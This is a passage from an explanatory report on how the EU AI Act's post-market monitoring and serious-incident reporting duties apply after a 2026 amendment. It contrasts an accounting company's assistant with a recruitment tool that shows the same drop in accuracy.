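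It is less clear whether the monitoring and reporting duties apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not those two articles. It is hard to see how a provider can owe duties for a category that doesn't yet apply, and a company that makes such products shouldn't rely on either reading without legal advice. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the Commission's final guidance on serious incidents to apply from August 2026, a date set before the postponement. The amendment also removed the requirement that providers follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

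Article 55 separately requires the companies behind the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't delay this requirement. The Claude faults probably wouldn't have qualified, because neither of Anthropic's postmortems describes the kind of harm the Act lists.

The accounting company's assistant falls into neither group. Since August 2026 the company has had to tell users they are dealing with an AI system, but these provisions don't require it to notice that 4% of requests get worse answers, or to tell anyone.

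A recruitment tool with the same drop in accuracy would be treated differently once the high-risk rules apply. Its provider would need a monitoring plan that covers performance, and a good plan would detect the drop. The provider would have to report the drop only if it led to a listed harm, for instance if the errors mainly affected applicants of one ethnic group and so breached the law against discrimination. The provider would have to examine the results by group to find this out, because overall accuracy might have fallen by little more than a point.
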